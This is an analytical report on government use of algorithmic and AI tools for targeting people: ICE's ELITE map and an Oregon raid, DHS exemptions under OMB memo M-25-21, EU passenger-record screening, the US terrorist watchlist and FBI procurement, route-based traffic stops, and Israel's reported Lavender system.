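On 30 October 2025, immigration officers in three unmarked vehicles waited outside an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon. That December a deportation officer, whom court records identify only as J.B., testified that ELITE was "kind of like Google Maps" and showed how many people were living in an area and how likely they were to be there. J.B. said officers would choose a denser area over a house with one pin and perhaps a 10% chance that the person lived there. J.B. also suggested that the team had used ELITE to generate leads for Woodburn.

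Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reconstructs the raid from testimony and the judge's opinion. ICE's Portland field office sent the team to the complex based on "intelligence". One officer called the site "target rich" in a group chat because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or "immigration nexus". Officers sent a colleague random licence plate numbers to look up. When a man got into a white van, officers found that its registered owner was on a target list and followed the van without confirming who was driving.

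The officers broke a window of the van and pulled out a 45-year-old woman, known in court as M-J-M-A-. One of them photographed her and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app, which returned only a "similar person". A second search returned somebody else. The officers arrested her anyway, and her lawyers say the operation led to more than 30 other arrests.

An "immigration nexus" could be any past contact with the immigration authorities, even by someone who arrived lawfully and later became a citizen. The judge also cited testimony that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate".

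It is uncertain how much ELITE contributed to M-J-M-A-'s arrest. J.B.'s testimony links ELITE to the choice of location, but the officers may have looked up the licence plates in a different database, and they didn't know who she was when they stopped the van. If the officers went to Woodburn because of the map, it exposed her to arrest even though it didn't identify her.

### The arithmetic of a crowded building

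J.B.'s preference for dense areas makes sense if the aim is to find as many listed people as possible. Suppose a team can go to a house with one pin, scored 10, or to a building with 200 adults and 40 pins, each scored 50. If a score is the percentage chance that the listed person lives at the address, the team can expect to find 0.1 listed people living at the house and 20 in the building. Each address in the building is as likely to be wrong as right, but if the errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that between 14 and 26 of the 40 people live there. The team can be confident that many listed people live in the building without checking any of the addresses, though less so if all 40 came from one outdated file.

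The map is a much poorer guide to the people leaving the building. Suppose ICE may lawfully deport only a quarter of those listed, because the rest are citizens or legal residents. On average, the map will then have correctly placed five deportable people among the building's 200 adults, or one in 40. Even if every address were correct, the share would rise only to one in 20. An ICE agent in the Oregon case testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A team with that goal would fall short in this building even if it found all five, so it would have to go elsewhere or arrest people the map had not correctly listed.

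Officers also have a legal reason to wait outside. According to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest people*, a numerical address score doesn't by itself establish the probable cause a judge needs to authorise entry into a home. ICE generally relies on its own administrative warrants and arrests people in places such as car parks and courtyards. The article suggests this is why ELITE seems designed for areas rather than single addresses.

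Neighbourhood raids also affect bystanders. In January 2026 Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, defended officers who asked people near a target to prove their identity, calling this "targeted enforcement". Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, objected that standing near an ICE operation hardly suggests that someone is in the country illegally. The same objection applies to living in a building with many pins on ELITE's map.

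### When AI counts as "high-impact"

The federal rules on such tools come from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Vought (2025) ordered agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains that the memorandum presumes certain uses are high-impact, including some in law enforcement, but lets agency officials decide that a particular use does not meet the definition.

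FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists the safeguards for high-impact AI:

- testing before deployment
- an assessment of the AI's likely impact
- monitoring for harmful effects
- adequate training for the people who use it
- fail-safes that minimise harm
- a consistent way to appeal
- a way for users to give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or safely stop using the AI. The Woodburn raid took place five months before that deadline, so a high-impact label would not yet have forced ICE to do either. Mobile Fortify, which did have the label, had been in use since May 2025, but in January 2026 ICE had not finished its impact assessment and had neither a fail-safe nor a way to appeal.

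Froude (2026) notes in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the safeguards in M-25-21. The memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, and it creates no rights for the public. In Europe, a court decides whether an organisation "draws strongly" on a score, whereas M-25-21 leaves the equivalent judgement about an agency's use of AI to the agency itself.

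Vought also limits the requirements to those functions of a system that use or rely on AI. This matters for ELITE because a map with pins does not need AI.

### DHS's reasons for exempting ELITE

*Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in DHS's public inventory of AI uses, describes a limited role for the AI. Commercial language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, which are often hard to read. DHS argues that these outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for significant decisions. It adds that officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs before determining actions" and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

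The narrow description is the strongest part of this argument. Copying an address from a warrant into a database is clerical work, and a confidence score based on an address's source and age could be a simple formula. If the language models only extract addresses, M-25-21 may not apply to the map, the score or the drawing tool, however much officers rely on them. The Xinjiang platform also seems to have worked largely by simple rules, so a regulation that covers only AI can miss the part of a system that affects people most. However, the same DHS entry describes ELITE's output as "enriched leads", from which officers choose the "actionable" ones, so officers receive possible targets as well as tidier addresses.

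The claim about validation is harder to reconcile with the testimony. In Woodburn, the officers did not confirm who was driving the van before they followed it. The user guide requires officers to check whether ICE could deport the people living at an address, and even a thorough check of the addresses themselves would not have told them that. J.B.'s reason for choosing dense areas also makes validation less necessary to the team, which can pick a promising building without knowing which addresses are right.

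The testimony concerns one operation, so it doesn't disprove DHS's claim for ICE as a whole. Officers elsewhere may check every name. Automation bias, in the sense of blind trust in the software, also doesn't explain the raid, because the officers described their leads as generally inaccurate. They seem to have doubted the individual entries but still used the map to choose a location.

The evidence about supervisors is mixed. NBC News cites six current and former officials who said that ICE had ended a requirement, in place for more than 15 years, that officers submit a form about the target for a supervisor's approval before an operation. The form included known addresses and immigration history. One source said it was hard to complete when the plan was to meet in the car park of a hardware shop. ELITE's own approval step may have replaced some of this work, but approving a list of pins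 does not authorise the arrest of a passer-by.

### What the inventories count

DHS published its 2025 inventory on 28 January 2026, and journalists have reported different totals from it. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) counts every entry, including systems still in development, while FedScoop counts only the active ones.

| January 2026 inventory | Total | High-impact | Presumed high-impact, then exempted | Not high-impact |
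|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 238 | 55 | 49 | 134 |
| Active systems | 205 | 51 | 46 | 108 |

ELITE is among the 46 active systems that DHS exempted. According to FedScoop, DHS justified most of these exemptions by saying that the AI plays a supporting role. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that 86 of the 238 entries concern law enforcement and that DHS labelled 35 of those high-impact.

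DHS applied a similar rule from the Biden administration in an earlier inventory, from December 2024. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that it listed 158 active systems, 39 of which DHS considered to affect rights or safety. That is about a quarter, the same share of active systems that were classed as high-impact in January 2026. The two categories differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that DHS did not suddenly start exempting its tools under the new memorandum. Just Security found that DHS had first presumed that every use of AI in immigration affected people's rights, then withdrew that presumption for many uses.

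An inventory is also only as reliable as the department's reporting. DHS's inspector general noted in February 2025 that the department had initially left out 66 uses of AI, including ICE's face recognition system.

In July 2026, months after the April deadline, DHS posted a revised version that generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact systems and changed several labels. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that polices the border, downgraded an identity app for travellers to the exempted category without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier account of the safeguards. DHS did give a reason for downgrading a visa database. It upgraded one tool, an airport security system called Answer Engine, but described an appeal process as not applicable.

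ICE reclassified its licence plate reader from active use to a pilot and deleted the information about safeguards, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements if they are small and short enough and meet other conditions. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews, which the January version listed as not yet deployed, had been in use since June 2025. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told FedScoop that a system's file contains less information once DHS decides the system is lower risk. DHS therefore publishes the least about the exemptions, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

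### Border towers and the Hurricane Score

DHS has also exempted the surveillance towers that the defence company Anduril built for the border. Cameras on the towers scan for people, vehicles and animals. When the software classifies something as probably a person, it alerts border agents. DHS argues that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect".

Froude objects, with good reason, that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed patrols go. Agents can correct false alerts by looking at the picture and seeing, for example, that a cow caused the alert. But they cannot review the people the software missed, and nobody will look for them. The alerts also contain nothing about a person's legal status, so a hiker and a smuggler may receive the same visit. A tower at least detects someone who is there, whereas ELITE's pins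 may mark people who moved away years ago, so officers meet their former neighbours instead.

ICE's Hurricane Score graded individuals from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while they lived in the community and waited for ICE to process their cases. ICE first used it in February 2019. The software learned from earlier cases, and a higher score could lead to closer supervision. Officers considered the score "along with many other factors", according to the inventory entry that Hendrix quotes.

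Even so, DHS labelled the Hurricane Score high-impact. That is hard to reconcile with the argument for ELITE, because other evidence and a human decision did not exempt the score. One difference is that a score attached to a named person directly affects how officers treat that person. But according to J.B.'s testimony, ELITE also directly affects where officers make arrests.

Classifying the score as affecting people's rights had some benefits. As a result, DHS's 2024 inventory had to describe the risks, including high scores for people unlikely to abscond. A review by Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, found that ICE was not testing the score enough for bias. Further tests found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to continue them. The lack of demographic bias in these tests does not show that the score predicted absconding well. ICE had retired it by July 2026, and Valerie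 Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that it had not helped in the way ICE intended.

### How much influence should count

Froude argues more generally against the exemptions. By the time an officer sees the software's output, the software has already selected some information and left out the rest, and the officer can't forget what it showed. In her view, nobody can review an output without being influenced by it, so having a person make the final decision does not show that the decision was independent. The experiments on automation bias only partly support her, since the West Point cadets usually resisted wrong advice.

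The strongest reply is that this argument would make nearly every tool high-impact. Translation software influences an officer who reads a foreign letter, and a search engine influences an officer by ranking one file above another. DHS would have to assess and monitor all 205 of its active systems, when it already missed the deadline with about 50. Staff who had to write an impact assessment for a document search tool would have less time to assess face recognition. Vought also tells agencies that their precautions should be proportionate to the risk.

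The reply is a good objection to a test under which any influence counts, but critics of the exemptions do not need such a test. As Just Security points out, M-25-21's phrase "a principal basis", which the Biden administration also used, requires only that the output be an important factor in the decision, not the main reason for it. Wirtschafter nevertheless called this "a pretty high definitional bar", and Just Security concedes that the importance of one factor among many is hard to measure.

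One could measure an output's influence on a decision by asking whether officers would have acted differently without it. Without the tower's alert, agents would usually have had no reason to send a patrol to that spot, so the alert is a principal basis for sending it. Without the translation of a routine letter, the officer would have asked a colleague and probably reached the same decision. The Hurricane Score would fall in between, depending on how often officers chose a different level of supervision because of it.

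For ELITE, the result depends on the share of addresses on the map that come from the language models. DHS's inventory entry does not give this figure. If the models supplied two of the 40 pins in the hypothetical building, the other 38 would still send the team there. If they supplied 35, only five would remain without them, and the team might choose another building. ICE could test this by planning a sample of operations twice, with and without the extracted addresses, and comparing the locations. If J.B.'s account is typical, the map as a whole would almost certainly pass the test for a principal basis, but M-25-21 applies to the whole map only if the whole map relies on AI.

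### The Oregon case and the privacy questions

M-J-M-A- petitioned for her release on the day of her arrest, and ICE freed her within days. Her case then became a challenge to ICE's arrests throughout Oregon. NHPR's *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026) reports that on 4 February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered immigration agents in the state to stop arresting people without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape.

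The government argued that ICE's acting director had solved the problem in a January memorandum by telling agents to assess and document the risk of escape. The judge doubted that these instructions matched what agents had been doing. In his full opinion of 27 February, he described officers "casting dragnets" over towns where they thought farm workers lived. He also warned that the data behind their tools could be inaccurate and lead them to people who were in the country lawfully.

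According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the judge's order allows a warrantless arrest only if the arresting agent has probable cause to believe that the person is likely to escape before ICE can obtain a warrant. The government must document the circumstances of these arrests and report them every 30 days. The order does not prohibit ELITE, so officers may still use its map to choose a building. But a dense cluster of pins cannot justify a warrantless arrest, because it is not evidence that any particular resident is likely to escape.

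The order is preliminary, and the government appealed on 6 April. Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that the judge certified the case as a class action on 24 June and that it was still active in early November.

In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) ask whether ICE may combine addresses from HHS with its own records in this way. If ELITE counts as a "matching program" under federal privacy law, the agencies need a formal agreement and must notify people and let them verify their information before taking action against them. The researchers found no public record of an agreement and no clear sign that anyone had received notice, but they also found too little public information to establish that the law applies. It is also unclear whether anyone can challenge DHS's decision to exempt ELITE from the AI safeguards.

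Using such records can do harm even if every address is right. Georgetown Law researchers cited by Hendrix found that ICE's surveillance deters people from enrolling in healthcare, reporting crimes and connecting their homes to utilities. A victim of violence may not call the police if she fears that a report will add her to the map.

Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE and DHS for records about Palantir's tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE*. The group wants the contracts, training material, communications with the company and agreements with other agencies, which could include a data-matching agreement between HHS and ICE, if one exists.

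## Threat scores for travellers in European passenger data and the US watchlist

ELITE directed immigration officers to buildings where many listed people seemed to live, and the officers then had to identify the people they met. An agency that screens airline bookings knows who each traveller is but must judge from a few lines of booking data whether they are dangerous. In 2022 the EU's highest court set out what an official must check before acting on such a judgement. US rules require less of a police officer who meets someone on the terrorist watchlist, and officers who stop drivers on an algorithm's tip may not have to check it at all.

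### How a booking becomes a match

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, with details such as the itinerary, payment method, baggage and contact numbers. Under the EU's PNR Directive of 2016, they send these records to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit. The unit may use them only to fight terrorism and serious crime.

The unit's software compares each record with databases, such as lists of wanted people. It also tests the record against preset criteria, combinations of details that investigators associate with a crime. An invented example is a one-way ticket, bought with cash the day before departure, on a route that drug couriers use. A record that fits produces a match, the crudest kind of threat score because it has only two values. An employee must examine each match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

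The employee can usually settle a database match. If a passenger has the same name as a wanted man, she can compare their birth dates and passport numbers. A criteria match is harder to settle because every detail can be accurate even when the passenger is harmless. Confirming that the passenger paid cash shows only that the software read the booking correctly, just as an officer in Xinjiang could confirm that Ms T had received calls from abroad without learning whether she was dangerous.

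The software screens everyone on a flight, whether or not there is reason to suspect them. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme, and the country's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the EU.

### What the Court of Justice required

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the judges upheld the Directive but read it narrowly, on the principle that courts should prefer interpretations that keep a law valid. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a country may collect the data for flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine, present or foreseeable terrorist threat. The judges also limited the databases to those on people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. The preset criteria must take account of circumstances in a passenger's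 favour as well as those against.

*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, quotes the passage on AI in which the judges excluded self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The Directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which rules out criteria that software changes during use.

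The judges' other reason was that it might be impossible to understand why an AI program had produced a match, which would deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. In the cash-ticket example, the employee can look for an innocent explanation of each detail and may find that the passenger's employer sent him to repair a machine. If a neural network returns only the number 0.91, she does not know which details to check, and a judge who later hears the passenger's complaint will not know either.

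The passage leaves at least one case unclear. A unit could train a model on past smuggling cases, have staff approve it and then freeze it so that it never changes its own criteria. Read literally, the exclusion of self-modifying systems would not cover this model, but the objection to opacity would still apply if nobody could tell why it flagged someone. A short list of weighted criteria that staff can read should avoid both objections, even if a computer calculated the weights.

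Countries must give employees clear and precise rules for reviewing matches. An employee has to check whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the match is discriminatory. If her conclusion differs from the software's result, the police must give preference to hers. The unit must also document its processing so that others can check whether it was lawful.

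The passenger need not learn the exact criteria during the administrative procedure, but he must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the grounds, the evidence and the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. The Law Enforcement Directive also covers the units' work, but its wording appears to give passengers less than this.

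A Verfassungsblog commentary of 8 May 2023 points out that the judges treated false positives as a possible obstacle to proportionality but did not decide how many are too many. It adds that they never addressed the base-rate problem, although the units search for very few offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers a year. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the employees who review the matches.

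### How people get on the US watchlist, and off it

The FBI's Threat Screening Center, founded in 2003, combines the government's lists of known and suspected terrorists into the US watchlist. Federal agencies nominate people for it under guidance that is not public. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, a nomination must contain enough information to identify the person and a minimum amount of derogatory information.

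The standard for placing someone on the US watchlist is reasonable suspicion, lower than the probable cause that police need for an arrest. Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist*, a newsletter from a cryptocurrency policy group, cites an FBI rule that nobody may be listed solely for their race, ethnicity, religion or constitutionally protected beliefs and activities. Only the FBI can nominate US citizens whose suspected link to terrorism is purely domestic, according to Reason's *Minority Report* (2026).

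The US watchlist held about 1.2 million people in June 2017, including 4,600 Americans, according to the Brennan Center. Reason reports that it now has nearly 2 million names and that fewer than 10,000 were American when President Trump's second term began. A list this large can include a future attacker without helping anyone stop him. The Boston Marathon bombers and the Pulse nightclub gunman had all been on watchlists at some point.

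Police officers check names against the watchlist during traffic stops. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that an officer who gets a possible match is told to contact the centre, which determines whether the driver is the listed person. UCJIS's *Threat Screening Center File* (2026), guidance for police in Utah, adds that officers cannot arrest or detain anyone solely because of a match and must not tell the driver about it. The call to the centre can correct a mistaken identity, but it does not require the officer to consider whether the original nomination was justified.

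Reason reports that audits have repeatedly found errors in the centre's data, but it gives no error rate. Travellers who think they are on the list can complain to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. Officials then review any record, but the government generally refuses to confirm whether one exists. The main exception is the No Fly List, a smaller list of people who may not board aircraft. US citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding can ask whether they are on it and may receive a summary of the reasons.

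Some people placed on the watchlist have sued. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents offered to take him off the No Fly List if he became an informant at his mosque. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed his lawsuit to continue even though the government had already removed him from the list. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), the Court let men with a similar complaint seek damages from individual agents. *Reason* correctly counts both cases as defeats for the government, but neither ruling decided whether the watchlist is lawful.

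### What the FBI asked suppliers for

On 27 March 2026 the FBI posted *Threat Screening Center AI Enhancement* (2026), a "sources sought" notice, which agencies use to find out what suppliers could offer before deciding whether to invite bids. The FBI wanted to automate "time-intensive, repeatable manual tasks", find gaps in the centre's data and query other systems to fill them. The notice closed on 10 April, with no award recorded.

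Reason obtained the accompanying document, which lists predictive modelling as one of six requirements. When new data arrives, the system must compare it with existing records to "predict where additional relevant information may be derived across federated systems". This sentence is about predicting where to find information, but Reason concludes that the centre wants AI to help predict who might be a terrorist. Coin Center's writer, who also read the document, was unsure what it meant.

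Under the narrower reading, the tool is useful. A watchlist record might contain a common name but no birth date, so that it fits 300 innocent drivers as well as the suspect. Software could link the record to an old visa application that probably belongs to the same man and retrieve his birth date. If the drivers' birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, the chance that any of the 300 shares his is under 2%. More complete records would spare many innocent people a call to the centre.

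But an agency could use the same comparison to look for new suspects. Software that measures how closely a new record resembles those of listed people will also find similar people who aren't listed, and an analyst could treat someone with a 94% resemblance as a candidate for nomination. According to Coin Center, the document's requests also include "actionable guidance where appropriate", a phrase loose enough to cover this use. The requirement for "traceable lineage" would let the analyst see where each piece of data came from and catch a wrong birth date. It would not necessarily explain why the model rated two people as alike, which was the European judges' concern about opaque systems.

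The FBI already uses at least two other software tools to connect records about people and is considering a larger project, according to Biometric Update's *FBI plans investigative data consolidation to expand biometric and AI analysis*.

| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Threat Screening Center AI Enhancement | Fill gaps in watchlist data, predictive modelling | Market research closed in April 2026, no award recorded |
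| Enterprise Data Management System | Common store of investigative data, prepared for AI analysis | Market research in November 2026, no contract for the overall project |
| Identity index | Find all records about the same individual | In use since March 2025 |
| Tool for the National Data Exchange | Extract information about people from written police records to generate leads | In use since June 2025 |

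The FBI decided that the identity index was not "high-impact" AI because its output is not a principal basis for significant decisions. DHS makes the same argument for ELITE. Biometric Update's account does not connect either working tool to the watchlist. So the claim that the FBI already predicts who will become a terrorist goes well beyond the evidence, although the bureau has some of the software it would need to make such predictions.

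### Two memoranda called NSPM-7

The FBI document cites National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) as part of the basis for the centre's work. Trump has signed two memoranda with that number. IBTimes UK's *Trump Pre-Crime AI Plan Would Mine Ordinary Citizen Data To Flag Threats* assumes the FBI meant the one from September 2025, which concerns political violence. Coin Center says the document cites the 2017 memorandum, and Reason thinks this is likely.

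The 2017 memorandum, *Integration, Sharing, and Use of National Security Threat Actor Information*, fits the context better than the 2025 one, which does not mention the watchlist. In it, Trump told agencies to share data that identifies people in five categories: cyber attackers, foreign spies, military threats, international criminals and weapons proliferators. None of the categories refers to political views. Chesney's *NSPM-7* (2017) describes the memorandum as extending to other threats an approach the government already used for terrorists. Agencies must have safeguards in place before they use the data in a way likely to deny someone a benefit.

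The citation is therefore weak evidence of a plan to score political views. The possibility is still worth taking seriously because the FBI also has to carry out the memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). In it, Trump attributes recent violence to people who share motivations including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". He orders the attorney general to identify behaviours, recurrent motivations and other signs common to the organisations behind the violence. A developer could easily turn such a list into inputs for a predictive model.

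The administration says its purpose is to stop political violence before it occurs. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025), cites the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and two attempts on Trump's life. The memorandum directs investigators towards potential federal crimes and people who fund them, and requires the investigators to act within the law. Human Rights First's *Presidential Memo Purporting to Counter Domestic Terrorism and Political Violence* argues that the memorandum conflates violent conduct with protected protest, speech and association.

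Detectives who already have evidence that someone bought explosives may reasonably use that person's writings to establish a motive. But software that starts with people's writings will mostly flag people who have done nothing, because very few people with strong political opinions attack anyone.

Political views could also affect a model without appearing as a separate input. Reason reports that the administration has labelled the International Anti-Fascist Defense Fund, a bail fund with American donors, as terrorist. The National Counterterrorism Center, which passes nominations to the watchlist, is investigating the fund. If analysts opened files on many donors, a model used to find similar people would give weight to donations, even if no donor had been violent. The FBI's ban on listing someone "solely" for protected beliefs or activities might not help a donor who had also travelled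 abroad to a political meeting.

The centre attributes its wider mission to organised crime. It dropped the word "Terrorist" from its name in March 2025. The FBI's statement, which Punjab Outlook reposted as *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*, attributes the change to newly designated drug cartels and gangs. An unnamed official told Klippenstein, in *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7*, that the expansion beyond terrorism began under earlier presidents. But Klippenstein's *FBI's New Political Pre-Crime Center* reports that Trump's budget request describes a separate FBI-led centre, with staff from ten agencies, to carry out the 2025 memorandum. The request says this centre will "proactively" identify domestic terrorists and repeats the memorandum's list of motivations. This is much stronger evidence of interest in political views than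 the citation in the procurement document, but it does not show that the watchlist centre scores anyone's opinions.

### Drivers stopped because of their routes

Some US police already act on predictions about people who are not on any list. On 26 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that police increasingly stop drivers because software flags their routes as suspicious, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over*. Police have long used roadside cameras, which record each car's number plate, location and time, to find particular cars, such as stolen ones. The newer software searches everyone's movements for unusual patterns and uses them to pick out suspects.

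One woman in the ACLU report said an officer stopped her during a cross-country trip because a surveillance system had flagged her movements. Jay Stanley, who wrote the report, expects such systems to flag far more innocent people than offenders. His examples are evidence that these stops happen, but they don't show how often, or how many of them uncover a crime. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (2025), Stanley had already criticised the camera company Flock for offering this kind of alert.

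In November 2025 the Associated Press found that the US Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers, as PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025) reports. An algorithm flags cars based on their origin, destination and route. Federal agents may then alert local police, according to CBS News' *Border Patrol quietly monitoring U.S. drivers*. The ACLU of Maine says little is known about which movements the agents consider suspicious.

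Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025) describes the stop of a driver named Schott, who was on a work trip. The sheriff's deputy who stopped him had received information about him through a WhatsApp group in which state and federal officers discussed suspicious vehicles. Agents even knew that Schott had met a woman before the two drove to a business meeting. The deputy was relying on other officers' suspicions and had little means of checking them.

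In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic violation can justify a stop whatever the officer's real motive. An officer who receives an alert can therefore follow the car until the driver changes lanes without signalling. If he sees 50 such violations in a shift and stops three drivers, the violation makes each stop lawful, but the alert may explain why he chose one of them. Tom's Hardware reports that in some documented cases, officers have concealed the real reason for a stop.

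Police can fairly argue that detectives have always watched the roads smugglers use, and that officers don't need proof to follow up a tip. The Institute for Justice (2025), a libertarian law firm, objects that the government should not treat people as suspects because an algorithm flags their driving as unusual. It has sued Norfolk, Virginia, over a network of 176 plate readers. The argument for watching a smuggling route is reasonable, but watching everyone's routes and hiding the alert from the driver goes well beyond that.

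### What the official has to establish

Nadia, a hypothetical engineer, often buys one-way tickets at short notice because she never knows how long a repair will take. When she flies to Brussels, her booking matches the criteria for a drug courier. Before passing her name to the police, the unit's employee must find a reason to think Nadia may be involved in serious crime. The unusual ticket cannot be that reason on its own, because it is what the employee is meant to check. If the employee finds nothing else, the match should be rejected.

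When a US agency nominates Nadia to the watchlist, an official has to show reasonable suspicion. A police officer who later stops her for speeding only has to establish, with the screening centre's help, that she is the Nadia on the list. He still needs separate grounds to arrest her. But if the original suspicion was wrong, identifying her correctly only confirms that the mistaken entry is about her, and the officer is not allowed to tell her about it.

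On an American motorway, software flags Nadia's hired car for possible smuggling because she has driven to a border town and back twice in a week. The deputy who receives the alert can stop her once he sees her change lanes without signalling. The lane change is independent of the alert, but it has nothing to do with smuggling, so it cannot show whether the software was right. If the deputy's report mentions only the lane change, Nadia's lawyer will spend the hearing contesting the traffic violation and not the alert.

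## Lavender and the listing of suspected militants in Gaza

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army used software called Lavender during the Gaza war to rate how likely residents were to belong to armed groups, and bombed the homes of people with high ratings. The Israeli military denies that it chose targets this way. Neither side claims that the software ordered strikes by itself, so the dispute is mostly about what people checked before approving them.

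### How Lavender reportedly worked

The main account comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli publications. Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces their investigation of 3 April 2024, which relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage adds no new witnesses.

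The officers said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on data about known members, and it looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. His examples of incriminating characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving often, although civilians in a war also change phones and move often.

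People chose the rating at which a resident became a target. A senior officer, B., said that the number of people marked reached 37,000 "at its peak" but changed constantly with the threshold. When officers ran out of targets, they lowered the threshold, and at times the software then listed police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which would make such mistakes more likely.

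According to +972, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each rating. For suspected junior militants, B. spent about 20 seconds per person confirming, usually from a voice, that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

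Other software linked marked people to their family homes. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home, and the air force could then bomb the house.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is a separate system that proposed buildings as targets. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona, likewise describes the Gospel as a tool for fixed targets and Lavender as one for profiling people. A reviewer can compare a proposed building with recent images and perhaps see rocket launchers or a playground. Membership of an armed group is much harder to see, so a reviewer of Lavender's output would depend more on the records behind the rating.

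### What the Israeli military says

On the day the investigation appeared, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). It published a fuller reply in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. There, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" and that nobody may treat a person's presence in it as sufficient proof that he is a lawful target.

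According to the statement, a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. If the Gospel suggests a building, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion. Commanders must also assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and may not approve strikes by category.

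| Matter in dispute | Officers quoted by +972 | IDF | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender's output | A rating for each person and a list of those above a threshold | Cross-referenced intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack | The software's output and the history of its thresholds |
| Review of junior suspects | About 20 seconds, mainly to check sex | Independent examination by an analyst, then two further approvals | Logs of which files each person opened, and for how long |
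| Errors | About 10% in a sample | Fewer errors than without the tools, but no figure | The sample, the definition of a correct result, and later audits |
| Civilians in the house | An automatic estimate from pre-war records | An individual assessment using all reasonably available information | Strike files, compared with who was actually there |

Despite their difference in tone, the accounts agree that Lavender holds information on individuals and helps staff find suspected militants, and that people approve the strikes. The IDF denies that its tools "autonomously select" targets, but the officers' claim was that people approved the selections with hardly any scrutiny. Most of the IDF's reply describes its rules, which require a thorough examination. Without evidence that staff followed those rules in late 2023, the reply doesn't rule out that officers skipped the examination, or even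 that they were temporarily instructed to skip it during the war.

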